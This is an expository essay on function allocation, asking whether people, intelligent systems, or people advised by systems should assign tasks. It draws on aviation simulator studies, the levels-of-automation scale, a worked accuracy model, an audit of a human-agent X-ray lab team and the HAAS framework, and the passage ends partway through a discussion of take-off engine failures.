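# Who should assign the work: people, intelligent systems, or people advised by systems, and what each choice does to team performance

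## Three ways to decide who does a task

Function allocation means deciding which tasks people do, which tasks machines do, and whether that division can change during the work. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since about 1950, first for air traffic control and later for aircraft cockpits, undersea vehicles and many other kinds of work. For much of that time, a designer chose the division before anyone used the equipment. Some software and robots can now judge during the work who should do a task, so the authority to assign tasks could belong to the person, to the system, or to the person with the system's advice.

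In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) gave 24 non-pilots three flight-simulation tasks to do at once on a personal computer: tracking, monitoring and fuel management. The computer could take over any of the three. In each 30-minute session, participants worked by hand for ten minutes, with automation for ten, then by hand again. Researchers still use similar tests. The version that Vogl et al. (2024) describe adds communications as a fourth simultaneous task.

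Such a flight involves two kinds of decision. A *task decision* is the answer or action that the task calls for, such as how far to correct the controls or when to move fuel. An *allocation decision* is the choice of who does the task now, the person or the system. One of them can make the allocation decision and the other the task decisions. A pilot who switches on an autopilot has made an allocation decision, and the autopilot then makes the steering decisions on its own. A system might also hand fuel management back to a pilot, who then decides every transfer alone.

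Much of the published evidence on people and intelligent systems concerns only task decisions, such as when a doctor reads a scan, sees a program's diagnosis and keeps or changes her own. Nobody has asked whether the program should handle the scan without her. She can use the program's answer well by weighing it against the scan, but to decide whether to hand the scan over, she has to know which scans she and the program each tend to get wrong. A person could be good at one and bad at the other, so findings about advice on answers do not automatically apply to advice on who should do the work.

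In the 1991 simulation, task allocation followed a fixed timetable rather than decisions by the person or the computer. The timetable stood in for a system that would have made those decisions. The experiment can therefore show what happens to performance when a task changes hands, but not whether a person or a system would have picked better moments for the change.

### The three arrangements

Cui (2021), in *Decision-Making Dilemma in Human-Automation Interaction*, a dissertation at Georgia State University, distinguishes three ways of making allocation decisions.

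- **Human-Decides.** The person alone makes the allocation decisions. In the simulator, the participant would have a switch for each of the three jobs, and the computer would never touch it.
- **IntelSys-Advises.** The system recommends an allocation, and the person accepts or rejects it. The person may also reallocate at any time, without waiting for a recommendation.
- **IntelSys-Decides.** The system makes the allocation decisions with full authority. It takes over the tracking, or gives it back, and the participant works with whatever is left.

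Cui's second definition lets the person reallocate tasks at any time. Someone who can only accept or reject the system's proposals has less control than this, because the system determines when reallocation is considered. Cui also compared the three approaches in a game-based experiment with 881 participants and found that the effectiveness of each depended on the uncertainty of the task and the expertise of the person.

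Most of the relevant research does not use these names, so its terms need translating. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, sort automation by how it comes into operation. In *adaptable* automation, the operator adjusts the level or type of automation by hand, which matches Human-Decides. In *adaptive* automation, the system changes the level in response to the operator's workload and the situation, which matches IntelSys-Decides. In *static* automation, the remaining category, the division of tasks does not respond to conditions.

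The categories match only approximately. Vogl and colleagues class an ordinary autopilot as static, even though the pilot turns it on and off. By Cui's definition, turning it on is an allocation decision, so the arrangement is Human-Decides. The word "adaptive" has also changed meaning. Parasuraman and colleagues illustrated adaptive processes with a pilot who controls a function during moderate workload and passes it to an automated subsystem when workload peaks. Today most researchers would call that adaptable. The label on an older experiment is therefore a poor guide to who controlled the allocation, and the reader has to check the procedure to find out.

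A system that holds the switch needs some basis for using it. The 1991 report distinguishes four:

- **Critical events.** The system takes over a function when, say, more targets appear on the radar. This ties the change to the mission, but it assumes that the pilot cannot cope with the event, and sometimes the pilot can.
- **Measured performance.** The system reacts to how well the pilot is doing. The evidence arrives after the need has arisen, and in a highly automated cockpit the pilot may act too seldom to leave much to measure.
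- **Physiological signals.** The system can read these continuously, so they may give earlier warning. They are only as good as the sensors and the speed of the measurement.
- **A model of the pilot.** Engineers can build the model in advance and put it into a set of rules. Its value depends on the theory behind it, and a complex job may need many models.

Three of the four bases for assigning work are estimates of the pilot's current or predicted state. The fourth, critical events, does not depend on the pilot's state. A system with full authority can therefore follow a correct rule and still assign the work badly because its estimate of the person's state is wrong.

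### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The systematic study of the question is usually traced to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). Ten psychologists wrote it for the American board planning future air navigation, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor. They asked what people and machines should each do in such a system, and answered with a short list of relative strengths.

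| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
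| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and colleagues compared people with the machines of their own day and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, though later readers have often treated their list as a set of rules. Some entries are now outdated. For example, they found no machine that could reason inductively, but software that learns general patterns from examples is now common. They also named drawbacks that a comparison of abilities leaves out, including the need for training and the loss of skills that a pilot seldom uses. Contrary to common opinion, they argued that machines should monitor people, especially where safety is at stake, because people are poor monitors.

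A list of this kind guides a designer who divides the work once. It compares people in general with machines in general, so it does not account for a particular pilot who is tired in the last ten minutes of a flight. In the same report, Fitts and colleagues wrote that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should make the decision. They meant this principle for dividing work between human operators, but it is closer to the present question. Pilots should make immediate flight decisions because they know about icing and the remaining fuel, while ground controllers should coordinate traffic because they know where it is over a wide area. Applied to assigning tasks between a person and a system, the principle favours giving the decision to whichever knows more about how well each will do the task, but it does not settle which one that is.

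Critics had a different objection to the list. They thought it encouraged engineers to look for points where a machine could simply replace a person, as Cummings (2014) reports in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) point out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do as well as taking work from them. In the simulator, for example, when the computer took over a job, the participants still had to supervise it and report small deviations in how it ran. Handing over the tracking therefore replaced a manual job with a watching job, a kind of work that the 1951 report considered people bad at.

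By the late 1970s, researchers were treating the division of work as something that could change. *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility Between Human and Computer* (Chu, 1978) examined this problem for situations with several tasks at once. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It introduced the *levels of automation*, a scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. Cummings reproduces the ten-level version. The scale covers decisions in general, and the last column below applies it only to allocation decisions.

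| Level | What the computer does | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Human-Decides |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Human-Decides |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | IntelSys-Advises |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | IntelSys-Advises |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | IntelSys-Advises |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Between IntelSys-Advises and IntelSys-Decides |
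| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | IntelSys-Decides |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | IntelSys-Decides |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | IntelSys-Decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | IntelSys-Decides |

Level 2 belongs under Human-Decides because a computer that lists every alternative gives no advice. For one task, the alternatives are the person or the computer. For three tasks, there are eight ways to divide the work between them, and a computer that lists only two of the eight has begun to advise.

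The closest older term for IntelSys-Advises is level 5, which human-factors researchers call management by consent or automation by consent. However, consent covers only what the computer proposes, while Cui's definition also lets the person reallocate tasks unprompted. Level 6, management by exception, is harder to classify because the person can veto a proposal, but silence counts as agreement. A pilot who is fully occupied with tracking may not have time to veto.

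An autopilot also shows why a single level of automation cannot describe a whole system. Its steering decisions are highly automated, but the decision to engage it may be at level 1. Two experiments on "highly automated" systems can therefore differ in who assigned the work.

### Formal and real authority

In Cummings's account, the scale mostly concerns who has the authority to make the final decision. Rules and design set that authority, but practice can differ greatly from them. Economists who study organisations separate *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A manager who signs every proposal from a subordinate without reading it keeps formal authority but has given up real authority.

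IntelSys-Advises can divide the work exactly as IntelSys-Decides would. This happens if, for example, the system makes 100 recommendations about who should take the next task, and the person accepts them all and never reallocates unprompted. The person still has the right to refuse, and probably still gets the blame when something goes wrong.

A person may accept most of a system's recommendations because they checked each one and found it sound, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that real authority has moved to the system. To find out, an experimenter has to include some wrong recommendations and see whether the person rejects them more often than the good ones. If the person accepts both equally often, they are not really deciding. People also need enough time and information to judge a recommendation. A pilot who cannot see why the system proposes to take over fuel management, for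 example, has little basis for refusing.

People can also have more authority than the formal arrangement gives them. If the system assigns work according to the pilot's measured performance, a pilot who works this out can get rid of a job by doing it badly on purpose. A person who can switch the system off has a good deal of power, whatever the design documents state. Reports of experiments usually describe the formal arrangement, so reading them properly includes comparing that description with what people did, where the data allow it.

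### How to measure a team

"Team performance" covers at least four quantities. *Accuracy* is the share of cases the team gets right or, in a continuous task such as tracking, how small it keeps the error. *Speed* is the time from the start of a task, or from a signal, to the response. *Output* is how much work the team finishes in a given period. *Errors after a failure* are the mistakes made after the automation breaks down or gives a task back and the person has to carry on.

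An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another. A system that assigns all the routine work to itself may raise output for months but leave the person unprepared when it fails. Fitts and colleagues argued in 1951 that a controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. Researchers now call that understanding *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably come next. In the 1991 simulation, participants reported about 40% of the small deviations in the automated functions. The researchers took this as evidence that people were supervising the automation as required, although the participants missed about 60% of the deviations.

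Each of these measures needs a baseline. Three natural ones are the person working alone, the system working alone, and the *best single member*, which is whichever of the two does better alone. Many experiments report only the first. Parasuraman and colleagues, for instance, measured the benefits of automation by comparing blocks of manual work with blocks of automated work. That comparison can show that automation helped the person, but not whether the two together did better than the automation would have done alone.

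Whether a team counts as a success can depend on the baseline. Suppose that the person alone gets 70 cases in 100 right and the system alone gets 90. The person decides who does what and keeps 25 of the 100 cases, picking them no better than chance. The team then gets about 85 right, which is 15 more than the person alone but 5 fewer than the system alone. A study that used only the person as its baseline would report a successful partnership. The team does worse than the system alone because the weaker member kept a quarter of the cases and was no better at those than at the rest. The team could have passed 90 only if the person had kept cases on which he does better than the system. The same loss appears under IntelSys-Advises when the person rejects sound recommendations, and under IntelSys-Decides when the system gives the person cases it would have handled better.

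Judged on accuracy alone, a team has to beat its best single member. In some jobs that member is the person by default, because a system that can only do the tracking cannot fly the aircraft. In others, such as sorting images, the system may be able to do the whole job alone, so a team that beats the person proves little. A team that falls somewhat short may still be worth keeping. Fitts and colleagues valued people for their flexibility, which they regarded as insurance against complete breakdown in an emergency. Without a system-alone condition, though, an experiment cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by keeping the person involved.

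Research on this subject is thinner than the number of papers suggests. In *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, Begum and Aqlan (2025) found 149 relevant papers published since 2000 and selected 17 for close analysis. Several of the 17 propose a framework for dividing the work and test it in simulation. Begum and Aqlan say the main task for future research is to study the mechanisms that connect a human-machine team's inputs to its outputs.

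## How the work is divided under each arrangement

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 US Army aviators each fly four ten-minute sessions in a flight simulation with four tasks. The aviators had to turn off warning lights within five seconds, retune a radio when they heard their own callsign, keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pump fuel to hold two draining tanks near a set level. Software could take over any of the tasks. The researchers made it about as good as a novice or slightly better, with target scores of 85% on the joystick task and 80% on the others, so that handing over everything would not always be the best choice.

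Suppose a pump fails just as a radio call comes in and the circle starts to drift. The aviator falls behind, and it would help if the software managed the fuel for a minute. Something has to trigger that change, someone has to decide on it using the information available, and the task has to pass to the software and later return to the aviator.

In the experiment's "voluntary" sessions, the software recommended changes and the aviator decided whether to make them, which is close to IntelSys-Advises. In the "forced" sessions, the software made the changes itself, as under IntelSys-Decides. No session left the aviator to allocate tasks without advice, so the Human-Decides version of the episode, in which the aviator has the same switches but no prompts to use them, is hypothetical.

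### Human-Decides

When the aviator notices that he is falling behind, he flips a switch to hand the fuel task to the software. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* points out that a colleague may notice first, but a person still triggers the change. The aviator can see all four tasks, feels how tired he is, and may expect a burst of radio traffic that no sensor could detect. He knows less about the software, because he can judge it only by how well it has done each task so far. Since he moved the switch himself, he knows whether he or the software is handling the fuel, and he can take the task back by flipping the switch again.

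The trigger is the weak point because an overloaded aviator has little attention to spare for noticing the overload, and so may act late or not at all.

He may also choose the wrong task. *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task's difficulty influences whether people delegate it, based on known tendencies for people to rate themselves better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. If that carries over to the cockpit, the aviator will keep too many easy tasks and hand over too many hard ones, whether or not the software is better at them.

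The aviator may fail to take back the fuel task because nothing prompts him to. If work is quiet while the task is still automated, he may have too little to do, and his attention drifts. When he does take the task back, he may not know which pump failed in the meantime, because he was not watching.

### IntelSys-Decides

A system that assigns tasks according to the pilot's state runs a continuous loop, which Vogl and colleagues divide into three steps.

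1. *Monitoring.* The system collects signals from the pilot's body, such as heart rate and pupil size, from behaviour, such as where the pilot looks, and from the situation, such as the phase of flight. Bodily signals are noisy and vary between people. Pupils also respond to light, so a brighter screen can hide a rise in effort.
2. *Estimating.* A model turns the signals into an estimate of workload, fatigue or vigilance. Models of this kind often fail to generalise from the people and settings they were built on, so the system may read a busy pilot who is coping well as an overloaded one.
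3. *Adapting.* When the estimate passes an upper limit, the system takes over a task. When it passes a lower limit, the system gives one back. It also has to settle which task to move and for how long, and it can relieve one burden while creating another.

Vogl and colleagues' software assigned tasks using workload scores calculated in advance rather than bodily signals, because the researchers consider reliable real-time estimates from such signals out of reach for now. They scored all 192 combinations of subtasks with IMPRINT, a workload model that originated at the US Army Research Laboratory. During a flight, the software looked up the score for the current combination. Because the researchers had scripted each flight, the software could also project the score five seconds ahead.

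In the episode, the failed pump, the radio call and the drifting circle together push the score above the upper limit (the red line). The software calculates that taking over the fuel task would lower workload most, and does so automatically. Once the score drops below the lower limit (the green line), the software automatically hands the task back. The aviator cannot refuse either change.

This design made the experiment possible, but it left out a large part of the problem because the score describes only the tasks. A tired aviator and a fresh one get the same number. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* explains that a person's capacity grows with skill and training and shrinks with fatigue, so the same load can be comfortable for one pilot and too much for another. The chapter lists hybrid triggers, which combine several kinds of evidence. A hybrid could, for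 example, use the pilot's heart rate to correct a task model, but noise in that signal would then affect the trigger.

The software also assigns tasks to reduce workload, not to improve accuracy, so it takes over whichever task relieves the aviator most, even one it does badly. This hardly mattered in the experiment because the software was about equally good at all four tasks, but it could matter a great deal with real equipment.

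The handover carries risks. An aviator who misses the change may keep trying to work pumps he no longer controls, or may get the tanks back in the middle of a radio call. In the forced sessions, the aviators scored 0.57 to 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions testing their understanding of the situation, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 in the voluntary sessions. A task can also pass back and forth between the aviator and the system. When the system takes over the fuel, the workload score falls. If it falls low enough, the system hands the task back and the score rises again. Setting the red and green lines further apart makes this less likely, but the aviator must then be more overloaded or more idle before the system acts.

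### IntelSys-Advises

In the voluntary sessions, the same score and two lines were used to make suggestions. When the score crossed the red line, the switch for the fuel task turned red to suggest that the pilot hand the task over. When the score fell below the green line, the switch turned green to suggest that he take it back. He decided whether to move the switch, and under Cui's definition he could also move it without a suggestion.

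This arrangement can combine the software's workload score and short forecast with the pilot's knowledge of how he feels and what he has seen the software get wrong. How much of the software's information he sees depends on the display. In half the sessions, he saw only the coloured switches. In the other half, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits, and gave him some control over how the software made its choices. Such an explanation helps a pilot judge a recommendation, but it also gives him more to read. Vogl and colleagues expected the panel to reduce workload, but it increased it.

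The software also recommends a handover when workload crosses the red line, which is when the aviator has the least time to think about it. He may miss the suggestion, dismiss it, or follow it without checking. Each suggestion adds a decision that he didn't have to make in the forced sessions. The software suggests taking the work back during a quiet spell, when the green switch is easy to ignore and the work may not look urgent.

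Advice therefore fails when the aviator rejects a good recommendation or accepts a bad one, and the two mistakes look alike to an observer. A small calculation can show how the harm from each mistake depends on how often the system is right.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a team has 100 tasks, and each goes to either a person or a system. Both would get the same 60 right. Only the person would get another 12 right, only the system another 20, and neither would get the last 8. The choice of who does a task therefore affects accuracy only in the 32 cases that one would get right and the other wouldn't.

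Let *h* be the share of the 12 tasks that go to the person, and *s* the share of the 20 that go to the system. Then:

Team score = 60 + 12*h* + 20*s*

| How the tasks are divided | *h* | *s* | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person does everything | 1 | 0 | 72 |
| The system does everything | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Human-Decides, with choices no better than chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 76 |
| IntelSys-Decides, with a fairly good allocator | 0.5 | 0.9 | 84 |
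| Perfect allocation | 1 | 1 | 92 |

As in the earlier example, random choices beat the person alone but not the system alone. For every ten tasks the person keeps at random, the team gets 0.8 fewer correct answers on average, so a person who can't tell which member is better at which tasks should hand them all to the system. To do better than the system alone, he needs *metaknowledge*, or knowledge of which tasks he can do correctly and which he can't. If he is equally good at spotting both kinds (*h* = *s*), he has to assign more than 62.5% of the 32 tasks correctly to beat the system alone, and more than 75% to beat the allocator that scores 84.

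That allocator identifies the tasks only it can do more reliably than those only the person can do. It keeps 18 of the 20 tasks in the first group, but gives the person only 6 of the 12 in the second.

Now let the same system recommend instead of decide. Of the 32 recommendations that matter, 24 are right (the 6 and the 18) and 8 are wrong. The person accepts right recommendations at rate *r* and wrong ones at rate *w*, and a task whose recommendation he rejects goes to the other member. He gains the right recommendations that he accepts and the wrong ones that he rejects:

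Team score = 60 + 24*r* + 8(1 − *w*)

If he accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, the team scores 85.6, which is better than letting the system decide. If he accepts 80% of the right ones and still 50% of the wrong ones, it scores 83.2, which is worse. Advice beats the 84 of IntelSys-Decides when 24*r* + 8(1 − *w*) is greater than 24. Moving the terms around gives 8(1 − *w*) > 24(1 − *r*), or:

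(1 − *w*) > 3(1 − *r*)

There are three times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so the person improves on the system only by rejecting wrong recommendations at more than three times the rate of right ones. Someone who rejects half of the wrong recommendations, for example, must reject fewer than one in six of the right ones. If the person rejects both kinds at the same rate, the results get worse as they reject more.

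The overall acceptance rate does not show this difference. The person who scores 85.6 accepts 80% of the 32 recommendations that matter, while someone who accepts 80% of both kinds of recommendation scores 80.8.

As the system becomes more accurate, a person has less room to help by overruling it, unless he is very good at spotting its mistakes. Suppose the system improves until *h* and *s* are both 0.9. It now scores 88.8 when deciding alone, and its right recommendations outnumber its wrong ones by nine to one. To improve on that score, the person must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one.

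The model measures only the number of right answers. It leaves out time, so a task that takes the person ten minutes counts the same as one that takes the system a second. It also leaves out handovers. If the person does 40 of the 100 tasks, the score is the same whether those tasks come in one block or are scattered among the system's, although scattering them can involve 80 changes of control. The person's effort is not measured either, though he has to consider all 100 recommendations to improve on at most 8, because he cannot tell in advance which ones matter. Finally, the model holds both members' abilities fixed, while a real person gets tired within a shift and may lose skill over months.

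### Shared authority in an X-ray laboratory

Real teams often mix the arrangements. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one scientist working with a team of AI agents at a synchrotron (a large X-ray source) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. They mapped thin films of tiny particles over three sessions and more than 50 active hours. After each measurement, the software chose where to point the beam.

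The scientist set the goals, such as finding the boundary between two regions of a film. An agent called the Team Lead turned each goal into tasks and gave them to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, steered the measurements and reported the results. The division of work among the agents was close to IntelSys-Decides. However, the scientist could also instruct any specialist directly, or cut all the agents off from the instrument by closing one program.

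Because the agents communicated in text, Luthra and colleagues had a complete transcript. They used AI models to identify each idea and decision in it and trace who had proposed or made it. The ranges below cover the three sessions.

| | Scientist | Team Lead | Specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions | 31–38% | 53–58% | 8–11% |
| Share of the decided ideas that each proposed | 21–24% | 49–55% | 21–30% |
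| Share of the decided ideas that each decided first | 40–47% | 45–53% | 7–8% |
| Share decided first, counting only other participants' ideas | 51–55% | 35–44% | 5–10% |

The Team Lead made more than half of the decisions and the scientist about a third, but nearly two-thirds of the ideas the Team Lead was first to decide on were its own. The scientist made slightly more than half of the decisions in which a participant ruled on someone else's idea. The Team Lead also influenced the scientist, whose decisions took up one of its ideas between 41% and 56% of the time. Although the scientist had formal authority over everything, real authority was divided, and the measured split depends on what one counts.

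The audit counts allocation decisions together with task decisions, so none of these figures is a share of allocation decisions. In one exchange, the scientist noticed an extra peak in a measurement, and the Team Lead agreed and assigned the analysis agent to look into it. A system allocated this work, although a person triggered it. Choosing a different rule for where to measure next is a task decision. The audit also gives large and small decisions equal weight, and the agent running the instrument asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly.

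The sessions also show why it matters who has which information. The Team Lead had confirmed a setting that allowed steps as small as 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements still fell on a 0.05 mm grid. The steering agent then found and corrected the fault in the code.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A human annotator checked 13 randomly chosen chains of events that the AI models had traced around a decision, and fully confirmed only 8, including who got credit for each step. Two AI models from another company confirmed 84% and 87% of a larger sample. All three sessions involved the same scientist and instrument, and none tried a different division of authority, so the study describes how one team shared its decisions but doesn't show that another division would have done worse.

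### Five ways to share a task

The worked example gave each task to one member. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) allows both members to work on the same task. HAAS, short for Human–AI Adaptive Symbiosis, is a framework with five modes for dividing work in software engineering and manufacturing.

| Mode | Person's share | System's share | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-Only | All | None | The person works alone |
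| Copilot | More than half | Less than half | The person leads and the system assists |
| Peer | About half | About half | Neither leads |
| Supervised | Less than half | More than half | The system leads and the person validates the result before use |
| Autonomous | None | All | The system works alone |

These modes describe who does the work, not who assigned it. Human-Only differs from Human-Decides because the HAAS software can assign a task to a person alone without asking them. HAAS as a whole is closest to IntelSys-Decides, within limits that an organisation sets beforehand.

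HAAS begins with the limits, checking a list of rules in order of priority and applying the first that fits. One example rule reserves regulatory reviews for a person. Another switches to Autonomous when the person's estimated fatigue passes 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, as an emergency measure for someone who can no longer work. Other rules only set a ceiling. A ceiling of Supervised, for example, rules out Autonomous and leaves the other four modes open.

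If no rule determines the mode, a learning program chooses among those that remain. The program is a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that tries options, records how well each turns out, and gradually learns which ones suit which circumstances. It gets results only for the options it tries, so it has to experiment. In the main tests, its reward combined quality, time, cost and the person's well-being, with the largest weight, 40%, on well-being.

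Fatigue can also change the split after HAAS has picked a mode. For a moderately complex task in Copilot, the system's share is 20% when the person's fatigue is 0.5 and 38% when it is 0.8. In Supervised, the person's share starts to fall once fatigue passes 0.65, but never drops below 10%. This spares a tired person some work, but the person's job in this mode is to check the system, so they may do the least checking when they are least likely to catch a mistake.

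Pelechano and colleagues simulated work under five levels of rules, from none to very strict. In both software and manufacturing, stricter rules mostly turned Autonomous work into Supervised work. In the standard software scenario, strong rules cut the Autonomous share from 55.5% to zero and raised the cost of a feature from about €161 to €199. In the standard manufacturing scenario, strong rules cut the Autonomous share from 40.1% to 3.1%, but the cost of a batch fell from about €147 to €139 and simulated fatigue also fell. Across eight scenarios, having no rules worked best in four and strong rules worked best in the other four. When the two standard scenarios ran for twice as long, moderate rules worked better than no rules in both.

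No actual workers took part. Pelechano and colleagues chose how quickly the simulated person tires, loses trust and loses skill, and they gave shared work a quality bonus. Under those assumptions, the simulation can show that the best level of control depends on the job, but it cannot establish that sharing a task improves the result, because the researchers built that improvement into the model.

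## The case made for each arrangement

Aviation researchers were arguing about whether pilots or automation should have final authority in the cockpit decades before anyone simulated rules like those in HAAS. Billings (1991) wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, in response to airliners that had begun to act without waiting for the crew. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 reconfigured its own systems after some hardware failures and, in some phases of flight, adjusted the aircraft and engines to fit an estimate of what the pilots intended. Accident rates had held steady or fallen for two decades, but Billings saw a new kind of accident. Sometimes the automation worked as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe at that moment. At other times, a usually reliable warning failed after crews had come to depend on it.

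### Human-Decides: someone has to be in command

For Billings, automation is a tool or resource that the pilot manages, along with the rest of the crew and the people on the radio. His argument runs from a premise about responsibility to requirements for the equipment:

1. The pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight.
2. The pilot must therefore be in command.
3. To command, the pilot has to be involved in the flight, and to be involved, the pilot has to be informed about it.
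4. Automation can fail, so the pilot has to be able to monitor it, which works only if it normally behaves predictably.
5. Pilots fail too, so the automation should also monitor the pilot, and each side needs information about what the other is trying to do.

Under these principles, a machine may watch the pilot but may not take over a task on its own authority. *Automation*, a set of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires that no automated system remove the user from command. The stated reasons are that the user is responsible for the task and that automation can fail. Only the second concerns performance, and it leads to several further arguments about what the person can do that the system cannot.

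One argument for having people assign the work is that they know more about the situation than the system does. Billings points out that weather is only partly predictable and that aircraft fail in ways no one planned for, such as the engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. People can pick out a faint signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and apply an old lesson to a new problem. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, argues that neither automation nor its designers can foresee every possibility in a complex environment.

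Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a change of runway that illustrates the point, although he uses it for another purpose. The pilots have set up an automatic landing on Runway 01 when a controller radios that strong winds require Runway 19, which has no equipment for automatic landings and is approached over mountains. Because of that call, the pilots have to disengage the autopilot and fly by hand. A system that assigned tasks by workload might have given the flying to the autopilot instead, because the manual approach is the stressful part.

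Billings based part of his case on the computers of 1991, which could learn from experience only in narrow, well-understood areas. The advantage he claimed for people shrinks as systems get better at handling situations their designers did not plan for. Anyone who relies on that advantage now has to show that it still holds for the particular system and job.

The argument from predictability depends less on the technology of the time. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman argue that people can more easily predict adaptable automation, which changes only when they ask it to. They compare using it to a supervisor delegating to a subordinate. Gloria Calhoun's 2022 review also favours adaptable automation. Inagaki shows how a system that takes over tasks without being asked can confuse its operator. Suppose it takes over a task under one condition but not under another that looks almost the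 same. An operator who mistakes one condition for the other won't expect what the system does, even though it has followed its rule correctly. Researchers call this an *automation surprise*. A more sophisticated rule may allocate tasks better on average and still cause more surprises, because people find it harder to learn.

Letting only the person switch work between themselves and the system prevents changes that the system starts, but the person can still start a surprising one by accident. Before an Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya in 1994, the pilot had unintentionally selected the mode that abandons a landing and climbs away. He knew the mode was on but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it. As he pushed the aircraft down towards the runway, the autopilot treated his force on the controls as a disturbance and pushed harder the other way.

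Inagaki also points out that a computer with full authority to assign tasks can fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or bad data. The operator may therefore have to watch it closely, in addition to doing the original work.

More recent arguments for human authority rely less on what people do better than AI. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) rank AI agents on six levels. Agents at the top level learn on their own, generalise to new situations and work with other agents. The paper argues that even these agents should not have final decision-making authority, and that people should define the fundamental goals and make the critical decisions. One of its concerns is that people who treat AI as a teammate could lose control of it. Improving the AI does not remove that risk and may make it more pressing.

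This position differs from Human-Decides. Doctors at a hospital could set its goals, make the critical decisions and keep final authority while software chose who handled each routine scan. The phrase "the human stays in charge" can describe any of the three arrangements, depending on which decisions a writer means.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for user control in everyday software as well. Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI* describes his 1997 debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they had information about the user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that people could understand and control. He has since argued that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a design can have high levels of both. Applied to assigning work, this means a person can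 have sole control over the assignments and still delegate nearly everything to the system.

### IntelSys-Decides: too little attention and too little time

Billings himself wrote that some tasks need automation because they are so urgent that people may be unable to do them effectively. Those who favor letting a system assign tasks agree and add that people may also be unable to ask for help in time.

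In the 1970s, the engineer William Rouse developed the idea of changing the division of work during operation. He argued in 1988, in a passage Inagaki quotes, that someone with enough attention to instruct and supervise the system could probably do the task with little or no help. Mark Scerbo, who distinguishes changes that the person starts from changes that the machine starts, also argues for adaptive automation on these grounds.

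The argument for letting a system assign the work rests on three premises: heavy work increases a person's need for help, deciding to hand over a task takes attention, and heavy work uses up that attention. If all three hold, people will tend to ask for help too late. A switch that takes no thought to operate would weaken the second premise, but the person would still have to notice the problem and choose a task to hand over. The argument covers only overload, so it doesn't justify letting a system decide when the workload is light. It also supports letting the system start a handover more strongly than it supports forbidding the person to refuse one.

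Some emergencies leave no time for a person to refuse a system's action. Inagaki cites a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. The computer does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard enough, but it takes control and flies the avoidance manoeuvre if the pilot does not respond. The US Navy's Aegis combat system has a mode that defends the ship without operator action, because an attack may leave too little time for a person to complete the necessary steps.

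### An engine failure during take-off

Inagaki's main example is an airliner that loses an engine while accelerating along the runway. The pilot can stop, or take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. The rule is to stop below V1, the take-off decision speed, and to continue at or above it. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms to a failed engine, and the sensor may have given a false alert. The message "Engine failure" has opposite implications before and after V1, so the pilot has to interpret it. Designers already accept that a crew can take in only limited information at this point, so if an engine catches fire during take-off,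 the fire bell may not sound until the aircraft reaches, say, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1.

Allocation here means choosing who makes the task decision of whether to stop. Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alert sounds, multiplying the loss from each possible mistake by its probability. His model allows for false alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate because they cannot tell whether the alert is true, and losses that vary with the circumstances.

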